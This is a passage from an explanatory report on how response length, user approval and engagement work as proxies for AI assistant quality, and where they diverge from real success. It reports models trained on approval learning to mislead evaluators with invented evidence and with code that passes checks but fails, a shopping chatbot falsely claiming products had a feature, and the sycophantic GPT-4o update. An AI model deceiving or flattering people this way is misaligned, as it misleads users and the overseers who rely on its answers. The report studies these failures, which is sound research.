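YapBench's examples show that extra text can hurt or help. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 kilometres. It then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 kilometres, is larger, an error that a one-word answer would have avoided. Asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that a desert is defined by low precipitation, not heat. YapBench counts that explanation as excess, but many people would otherwise have asked why the answer wasn't the Sahara.

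### When a longer answer helps

Borisov and colleagues say detail helps in step-by-step instructions, teaching and drafting a careful message. They plan to add such tasks to YapBench as a control, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for leaving out useful detail.

Procedures are the clearest case where a longer answer can help. If it takes eight steps to move an email account to a new provider, an answer that gives only seven won't work. The right length depends on the procedure and on what the reader already knows, so an expert may need only the one unusual step.

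In teaching, the final answer is often the least important part. A pupil who asks how to solve an equation and receives only "x = 4" can complete the homework but still can't solve the next problem. Checking the final answer would give "x = 4" and a full explanation the same mark, so the comparison in Laban and Hayashi's maths task is weak evidence about tutoring.

A longer answer can also save the user a follow-up question. Suppose an extra sentence takes each reader 4 seconds, and a follow-up question takes 60 seconds to type, wait for and read. The extra sentence then saves time overall only if it prevents a follow-up from more than one reader in fifteen. Intercom's slightly higher resolution rate on its "Comprehensive" setting fits the idea that customers often need the extra detail.

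A longer answer can save a turn when the request is complete and the user's next question is predictable, because the assistant can answer that question in advance. If the request is missing something important, a long answer has to fill the gap with guesses, and a short question is usually better. This is why long early answers did badly in the results on split instructions.

### Hidden reasoning

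Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The product often hides this text or shows only a summary, so longer reasoning adds to the user's wait and the developer's bill but gives the user little more to read. Cost is better measured per successful task than per token. A model can reason at length and answer briefly. With reasoning switched on, the visible excess on YapBench rose from 267 to 800 characters for Qwen-Plus, fell from 426 to 215 for DeepSeek V3.2 and hardly changed for GPT-5.2.

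In early 2025, when a model's responses grew longer during training, researchers often took this as evidence that it was learning to check and correct itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checks of its final answers. As training went on, its responses grew longer and it got better at reasoning. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero as the first thorough replication of this kind of training, in which responses again grew substantially longer.

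*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) questioned this reading. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's try again" before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its answers with these phrases were not necessarily more accurate. They also found that the training algorithm itself could make answers longer.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

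The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

This quantity, the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than the group's average and negative for those that did worse. Training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely. Before doing so, however, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, $|o_i|$. The weight on each token is therefore

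$$w_i = \frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}$$

In a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in one of 1,000. Training therefore pushes the model away from each token of the longer answer only a tenth as hard, although both answers are equally wrong. Without the division, every token in both would get a weight of −1.

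The same division favours shorter right answers, since each token gets +0.01 in a 100-token answer and +0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Over many rounds, right answers should tend to become shorter and wrong answers longer.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition maths problems, using either GRPO or a version that leaves out the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Under both versions, answers grew longer as rewards rose, so dividing by length was not the only reason for the growth. But with ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. The changed version largely prevented this, and its wrong answers on test problems were much shorter, while accuracy held up. Because it dropped both divisions, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

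Others consider the effect modest. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the push towards short right answers and the push towards long wrong ones roughly balance within a GRPO training step, and the bias matters more in a related algorithm, GSPO. The net effect favours shorter answers when the model's accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the division makes the training updates noisier.

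Answers can therefore grow longer during training because the model is doing more useful work, because the algorithm does too little to discourage long wrong answers, or both. Tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately helps to distinguish these causes.

### When more reasoning raises accuracy

Some tasks are very hard without written reasoning. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested models on logic problems of increasing size. The accuracy of models that had to answer directly soon fell to chance or to zero, while reasoning models stayed nearly perfect and wrote more as the problems grew. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models on finding a particular sequence in a long text. All the models did much worse with little or no reasoning, and GPT-5.4's accuracy clearly rose as it was allowed more tokens. Both tasks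 have many parts, and a model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to do them all at once.

Harm from extra reasoning is harder to detect. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that both reasoning and ordinary models write more on harder problems. Models are also more often wrong on those problems, so long reasoning would be associated with wrong answers even if it always helped. A fair test has to compare different amounts of reasoning on the same problems.

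Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models with different penalties for length. Accuracy often rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base used about 6,600 tokens per answer and got 24.7% right, while the version with no penalty used more than 12,000 and got 19.5% right. The pattern also appeared in programming tasks. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, because its version without a penalty did as well as the best of the others or slightly better.

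Nohara and colleagues also had each model answer every problem many times and found that its most frequent answer kept improving with length, even where its average accuracy fell. An invented example shows how this can happen. With short reasoning, a model solves problem A in 9 of 10 attempts and problem B in 2 of 10, with most of the other attempts at B giving the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is 55%, and its most frequent answer is right only on A. With long reasoning, it solves A in 6 of 10 attempts and B in 4 of 10, and its wrong answers are all different. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but its most frequent answer is right on both problems.

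Whether longer reasoning is better depends on how the product uses it. It may help a system that generates ten answers and takes the most common one, but it may leave a user who receives a single answer worse off.

Extra reasoning can go wrong in several ways. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) builds on earlier findings that models often continue after reaching a correct solution and sometimes change it to a wrong one. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy rose with reasoning length, then fell as the output became repetitive. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the gains shrink before they turn negative, while 8,000 tokens cost 16 times as much as 500.

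*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that irrelevant material in the prompt can reverse the link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy. The study generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length, much as Laban and Hayashi had sorted conversations. With clean prompts, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on two benchmarks, including one that simulates customer service for a shop, and with lower accuracy on two others. With misleading text added to the prompts, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on all four. Like Laban and Hayashi's work, the study compared lengths that the models produced themselves, so confusion may have caused both the long reasoning and the wrong answers.

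Reasoning can't supply information the user hasn't given yet. In Laban and Hayashi's split conversations, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their scores on full instructions. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, kept 62%.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied and relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to check or combine them. A programming assistant can check its attempts by running tests, but an assistant giving advice on a difficult conversation with a boss has no similarly reliable check.

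Even for agents, which work in several steps and can often see the results, more reasoning does not reliably improve performance. Developers now offer settings for a model's reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents across benchmarks, in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. The paper points out that developers create these settings largely by rewarding models for different lengths of reasoning, which does not guarantee that a higher setting will do better on a particular task.

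## Do the answers people approve of work better?

People approve of an answer when they vote for it, press thumbs-up or accept a suggestion. Approval should be a closer proxy for success than response length, because somebody has at least looked at the answer. Three studies recorded both approval and success for the same answers: one on reading questions and programming problems, one on programmers doing short tasks, and one on medical cases. Approval and success diverged in all three, though the evidence is weaker than the studies' main claims suggest.

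### Training a model to convince evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes a model correct more often or only more convincing. They distinguish three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, measures what developers want, here a correct answer. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic score that imitates human verdicts and is practical for training. Maximising $R^{\text{train}}$ may also raise $R^{\text{human}}$, because the two share weaknesses, while leaving $R^*$ unchanged.

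Wen and colleagues trained two small models that are now long out of date, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B. Llama answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of a problem's unit tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and each test ran the program on a given input and checked the output.

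For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The correlation between actual correctness and the verdicts was only 0.49.

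The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
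|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate for problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

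The table also shows where the extra approval went. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. If the share of correct answers stays the same, and approval rises by $\Delta A$ and the error rate by $\Delta E$, then, as shares of all answers,

$$\Delta(\text{wrong and approved}) = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \Delta(\text{right and approved}) = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

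For programs, $\Delta A$ is 14.3 and $\Delta E$ is 14.4, so nearly all the extra approval went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The answers had become harder to fault. Before RLHF, the model might begin an argument for a wrong option by defending one option and end it by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests, which the programs often passed. In one pair, the program written after RLHF passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's own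 tests, against 58.3% for the earlier program.

Answers can also improve without winning much more approval. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the answers. Correctness rose, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this training had not improved the arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

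### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models scored each argument without any of the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

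They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

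Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies without the largest computing budgets also cut off long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, since people often approve answers without having read the source. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

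The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general. They fit the narrower conclusion that when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, training can make answers more persuasive but little better otherwise.

The programming result has held up better, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing. They accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The GPT-4o update is the best-known case.

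### Accepted code and finished tasks

Programmers approve an autocomplete assistant's suggestions throughout the day without filling in a rating. The assistant shows a piece of code in grey, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) made the early case for acceptance rate in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. They work at GitHub, whose assistant Copilot was then in an unpaid preview, and matched 2,047 users' survey answers to records of their usage. The survey asked how far users agreed with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Of all the measures tested, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the average answer, 0.24. The correlation for persistence, the share of accepted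 suggestions still unchanged in the code after a set time, was 0.06 at 30 seconds and zero at ten minutes.

Ziegler and colleagues had expected persistence to do better, but they offer the sensible explanation that a suggestion the programmer rewrites can be more useful than an obvious line left unchanged. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users, though, and the survey measured only how productive people felt. The acceptance rate also varies for reasons unrelated to the assistant's quality. Among users in the United States, it was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends.

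Ziegler and colleagues also warn against making the acceptance rate a target, because a developer could raise it by cutting each suggestion in half. Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If the assistant shows the second half only after they accept the first, there are 60 acceptances and still 70 rejections. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the programmers receive the same code.

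Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared approval with task completion time. They gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without an assistant, while others had either autocomplete or a chat window, using models that are now obsolete. The table compares three of the models. Times combine autocomplete and chat, and are relative to an average of 400 seconds per task without an assistant.

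| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b was the worst of the three by acceptance rate and users' ratings, but close to the best when measured by time. A model with a low acceptance rate can still provide a large benefit because the rate doesn't account for how much each suggestion helps. Fifteen accepted suggestions that save 5 seconds each save 75 seconds in total, while five that save 30 seconds each save 150.

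The evidence for this mismatch is weaker than it looks in the table. With about 30 people per group, a saving as large as CodeLlama-34b's would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if the model had no effect (p = 0.12). The gap between 5% and 9% acceptance could also be chance (p = 0.19), although the gap between 5% and 15% almost certainly isn't. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the model people approved of most was also the best of the three. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because the session was so short.

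The chat results give somewhat firmer support. People using CodeLlama-34b in chat finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). But they copied code from 27% of the larger model's messages, compared with 29% of the smaller model's, so an evaluation based on copying would not have shown the difference in speed.

Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. Of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with about 30% for the other two models. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In chat it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Fin's customers seemed to like a delay, but they were not in the middle of writing code. Participants also found the chat models' explanations too long, and one wanted only code unless the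 user asked for more.

Persistence matched the task times better than acceptance did. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were more likely to still be in the code after a minute than those from CodeLlama-7b. The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this seems to contradict Ziegler and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues compared how productive users of one assistant felt, while Mozannar and colleagues compared how long people took to complete tasks with different models. Acceptance may reflect how an assistant feels to use, and persistence may reflect the quality of its code, but this is a guess because the comparison included only three models.

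GitHub has since changed its targets for Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. This removes the reward for cutting suggestions in half, but it rewards length again, since a wordy solution that works scores higher than a compact one.

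Researchers still often take rejection as a sign of failure. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a finding that programmers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions and calls this a "high rate of unhelpful suggestions". Many of those suggestions probably were unhelpful, and reading them takes time, but a programmer may also reject a good suggestion just by continuing to type.

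### Clinicians' votes and safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expert raters look past an answer's presentation. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between pairs of answers to medical questions, without knowing which of 13 models had written each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, with −1 or below counting as a failure. These ratings are expert opinion, not records of what happened to patients, so the study compares clinicians' overall preferences with their judgements on specific criteria.

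Elhassan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Their main example is GPT-OSS-120B, the most preferred model, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. They contrast it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "more conservative" model that failed in 7.2%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in preference, so the example is weak evidence that clinicians prefer less safe models.

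The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate, but the figures it lists for 12 of the 13 models don't support this. Calculated from those figures, the correlation is about −0.06 using preference scores and about 0.11 using ranks, both practically zero. The reported correlation would mean that preferred models failed more often, as the paper claims, if preference is a rank with 1 for the favourite, but the opposite if a higher number means a more preferred model.

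The models didn't all answer the same questions. If they had, even a correlation of zero would be worrying. Five of the 12 models also answered questions about images, mainly electrocardiograms (ECGs). The ECG questions were extremely hard, and 86.9% of answers to them failed on accuracy. Overall, those five models failed on accuracy in 26% to 42% of ratings, while the seven models that saw no images failed in 0% to 18%.

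Such differences can hide a real link between preference and safety. If clinicians tend to choose the safer answer in each comparison, a model that answers only ECG questions and fails on 60% of them could still win most of its comparisons, because its rivals fail on 80% of the same questions. Another model that answers only easy questions and fails on 5% could lose most of its comparisons to rivals that fail on 2%. The first model would then have the higher preference score and twelve times the failure rate. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge the uneven case mix and caution against using their figures to rank models by safety.

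Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem. Elhassan and colleagues had the data to check a clinician's choice against that clinician's ratings for 5,168 comparisons.

| Rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower (contradiction rate) | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The paper emphasises that in 46.0% of comparisons the chosen answer was no safer than the other. Nearly all of those were ties, so safety gave the clinician no reason to choose either answer. When the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians chose the safer one 93% of the time, and when they differed in accuracy, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. Clinicians' choices therefore look like a good proxy for safety and accuracy, but these figures may overstate how good, because the same person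 made the choice and gave the ratings, and somebody who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers best predicted the clinicians' choices. They used a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the features don't help predict the choices and 1 if they predict them perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. "Surface" features, meaning length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, scored 0.588. The difference is small, and completeness is not obviously superficial in medicine, where an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign. The two groups overlap heavily. All the features together scored 0.731, so the surface features added at most 0.18 to what accuracy and harmlessness explained.

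Winning answers were longer than losing ones, but longer answers failed on harmlessness more often (49.7%, against 22.6% of shorter ones). Hard cases probably account for part of this, since they call for long answers and produce more mistakes. But across models, preference was also less correlated with accuracy for longer answers (0.01) than for shorter ones (0.62). This is only suggestive, because there were about a dozen models and the case mix was uneven. One possible explanation is that clinicians find errors more easily in short answers.

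### When approval is informative

Approval is most informative when the rater can see whether the answer worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this by changing when the rating took place. In their simulated shop, a chatbot knows the features of three products and advises a customer, played by another language model, who has a particular requirement. The customer's true benefit is

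$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if the product has it} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any suitable product. A customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 gets 0.8.

When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily but the true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to tell a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the products were 8K when none was. When customers rated the advice after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the chatbot said that no product was suitable. In a study with human participants, training on these later ratings also led to better purchases and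 higher satisfaction.

The explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen. The chatbot can influence that expectation by exaggerating, but exaggerating doesn't change the result. The experiment used small models, and its outcome was easy to define and arrived quickly, which makes it a best case for ratings given after the result is known. For many kinds of advice, no such result is available when a developer wants the rating.

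Whether raters bear the consequences of their judgments also matters. An evaluator who approves a broken program loses a small bonus, but a programmer who accepts one has to repair it and so has more reason to check it first. This may be why code staying in a file is a better sign that it works than the programmer's initial decision to accept it.

Having a stake in an answer is not enough to judge it well if its consequences come later. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on newer models, describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants preferred the endorsing answers, yet those answers made them less willing to repair a conflict. Their own relationships were at stake, but when they rated the answers they could not yet see how the advice would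 affect those relationships. A customer who confirms that a refund has arrived can judge much better because the result is already known.

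## What happens when engagement is the target?

Few users rate an assistant's answers, but everyone who uses the product produces engagement data. A long conversation, as noted earlier, can come from curiosity or from an unsolved problem. A short one is just as ambiguous, because people stop writing when they have their answer and also when they give up. (The containment rate, which counts every support conversation that ends without a human agent, has the same weakness.)

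### A search engine that earned more by getting worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who hadn't found what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more adverts, which were now more relevant compared with the results beside them. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search their two top long-term goals. The increases in the test were a poor guide to those goals because they came from worse search results.

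Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

$$\text{distinct queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters can't judge an A/B test by the number of users, because they decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session should ideally fall, since someone who finds the answer quickly has less to search for. But this number also falls when people give up, so a decrease is good only if users completed their task. That leaves sessions per user, which the team wanted to increase because satisfied users come back with new questions.

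A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug then raises queries per session to 2.3, and the slightly annoyed user has only 9.7 sessions a month. Total queries rise about 12%, to 22.3, although both factors have moved in the wrong direction.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it uses to judge experiments. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later textbook, that Bing still considers revenue but weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience.

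Sessions per user is still a proxy. The team would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. The account of the bug gives no figure for sessions per user, so the case is good evidence against counting queries or revenue alone, but weaker evidence that counting sessions would have exposed the fault. People may also take longer to change their habits than a test lasts. Kohavi and colleagues compare the bug to a shop that raises its prices, earning more at first but losing customers later. A blogger who had worked at Amazon, glinden (2012), recalls that pop-up adverts won A/B tests there and stayed on the site for months before the company could show that they were making customers less happy and reducing revenue.

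Developers of an AI assistant can split their message counts into tasks per user and messages per task. More tasks per user probably means people find the assistant useful. More messages per task is a bad sign unless the tasks have become harder or the user is enjoying the conversation, which is the whole purpose of some chatbots.

### Companion chatbots selected for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used engagement to choose what the chatbots said.

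The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, a small model by today's standards, which Chai had trained further on novels and other literature. The company then trained separate reward models on records of users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would keep writing after a given reply, another whether the user would leave the reply alone rather than press the button to generate a different one, and a third whether both would happen. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app displayed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself did not change, so this method optimises the proxy less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

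Irvine and colleagues tested the reward models on live users. The first test typically ran for about twelve hours and compared conversation length with and without a reward model. Promising versions went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. This test also measured retention, the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

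| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users replaced | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't replace the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% gain brings the number to about 13.

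A team that chose the version with the longest conversations would have picked the one with the smallest retention gain of the three. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% may not be. The paper's summary links an increase in conversation length of up to 70% to a retention gain of more than 30%, but the version with that retention gain had conversations only 16.8% longer.

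Irvine and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps a reply can keep someone writing, for instance by ending on a question, without making them want to return the next day. The table gives little reason to think retention rose because people replaced fewer replies, since all three versions reduced replacements by about the same amount.

Conversation length also depended on factors other than the text, such as speed. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds shortened them by 6%. At Intercom, much longer delays had slightly raised the share of customers who confirmed that an answer helped. The two products serve different purposes, but a team that looked at only one of these metrics could easily reach the wrong general conclusion about speed.

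A few very long conversations can also dominate an average. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages from their main metric. This is statistically reasonable, but it leaves out the conversations of the heaviest users, about whom readers might have the most questions.

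The study did not measure whether users were glad afterwards to have spent the time, or whether they slept less, saw friends less or felt less lonely. Users' star ratings come closest, but Chai used them as another training signal, and 84.3% of them were the maximum of four stars. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" in place of some figures. Its results are good evidence that developers can raise engagement by selecting replies for it, but they don't show whether users benefited, which Irvine and colleagues infer from the engagement itself.

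### How OpenAI came to release the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved both approval and engagement. The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial and that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

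According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI thinks the changes may have produced the flattery together, which would explain why testing them separately hadn't revealed it.

The candidates that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety went into an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

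The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it, so the testers had no score to weigh against the A/B results.

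OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The restored version, from late March, was milder but still had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

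OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That addresses part of the problem. But HH, which flattered users, had also won on daily return visits, at least over the length of an A/B test. That measure is close to the one Bing's team had chosen because it was harder to game. A longer test might or might not have shown users tiring of the flattery.

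In its later, more detailed statement, OpenAI promised changes that do not depend on users' approval or return visits. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It would also give more weight to the judgement of people who had tried the model, and might let volunteers test some versions early.

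Average engagement and satisfaction can hide serious harm to a small number of users, which is a reason to check for it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Individual cases can't establish how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 10,000 users in an A/B test would include about seven such people. If a new version made all seven worse, the group's average satisfaction would barely change. If they also began talking to it for hours every day, average engagement would rise.

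### Time spent and daily users

In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, as it prepared to test adverts, OpenAI was more categorical in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

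Those commitments cover less than they may seem to, because a company can ignore time spent while working hard to raise the number of people who use its product each day. OpenAI had said that it watches return visits, and later reporting suggests that it also tried to increase daily use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo set the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

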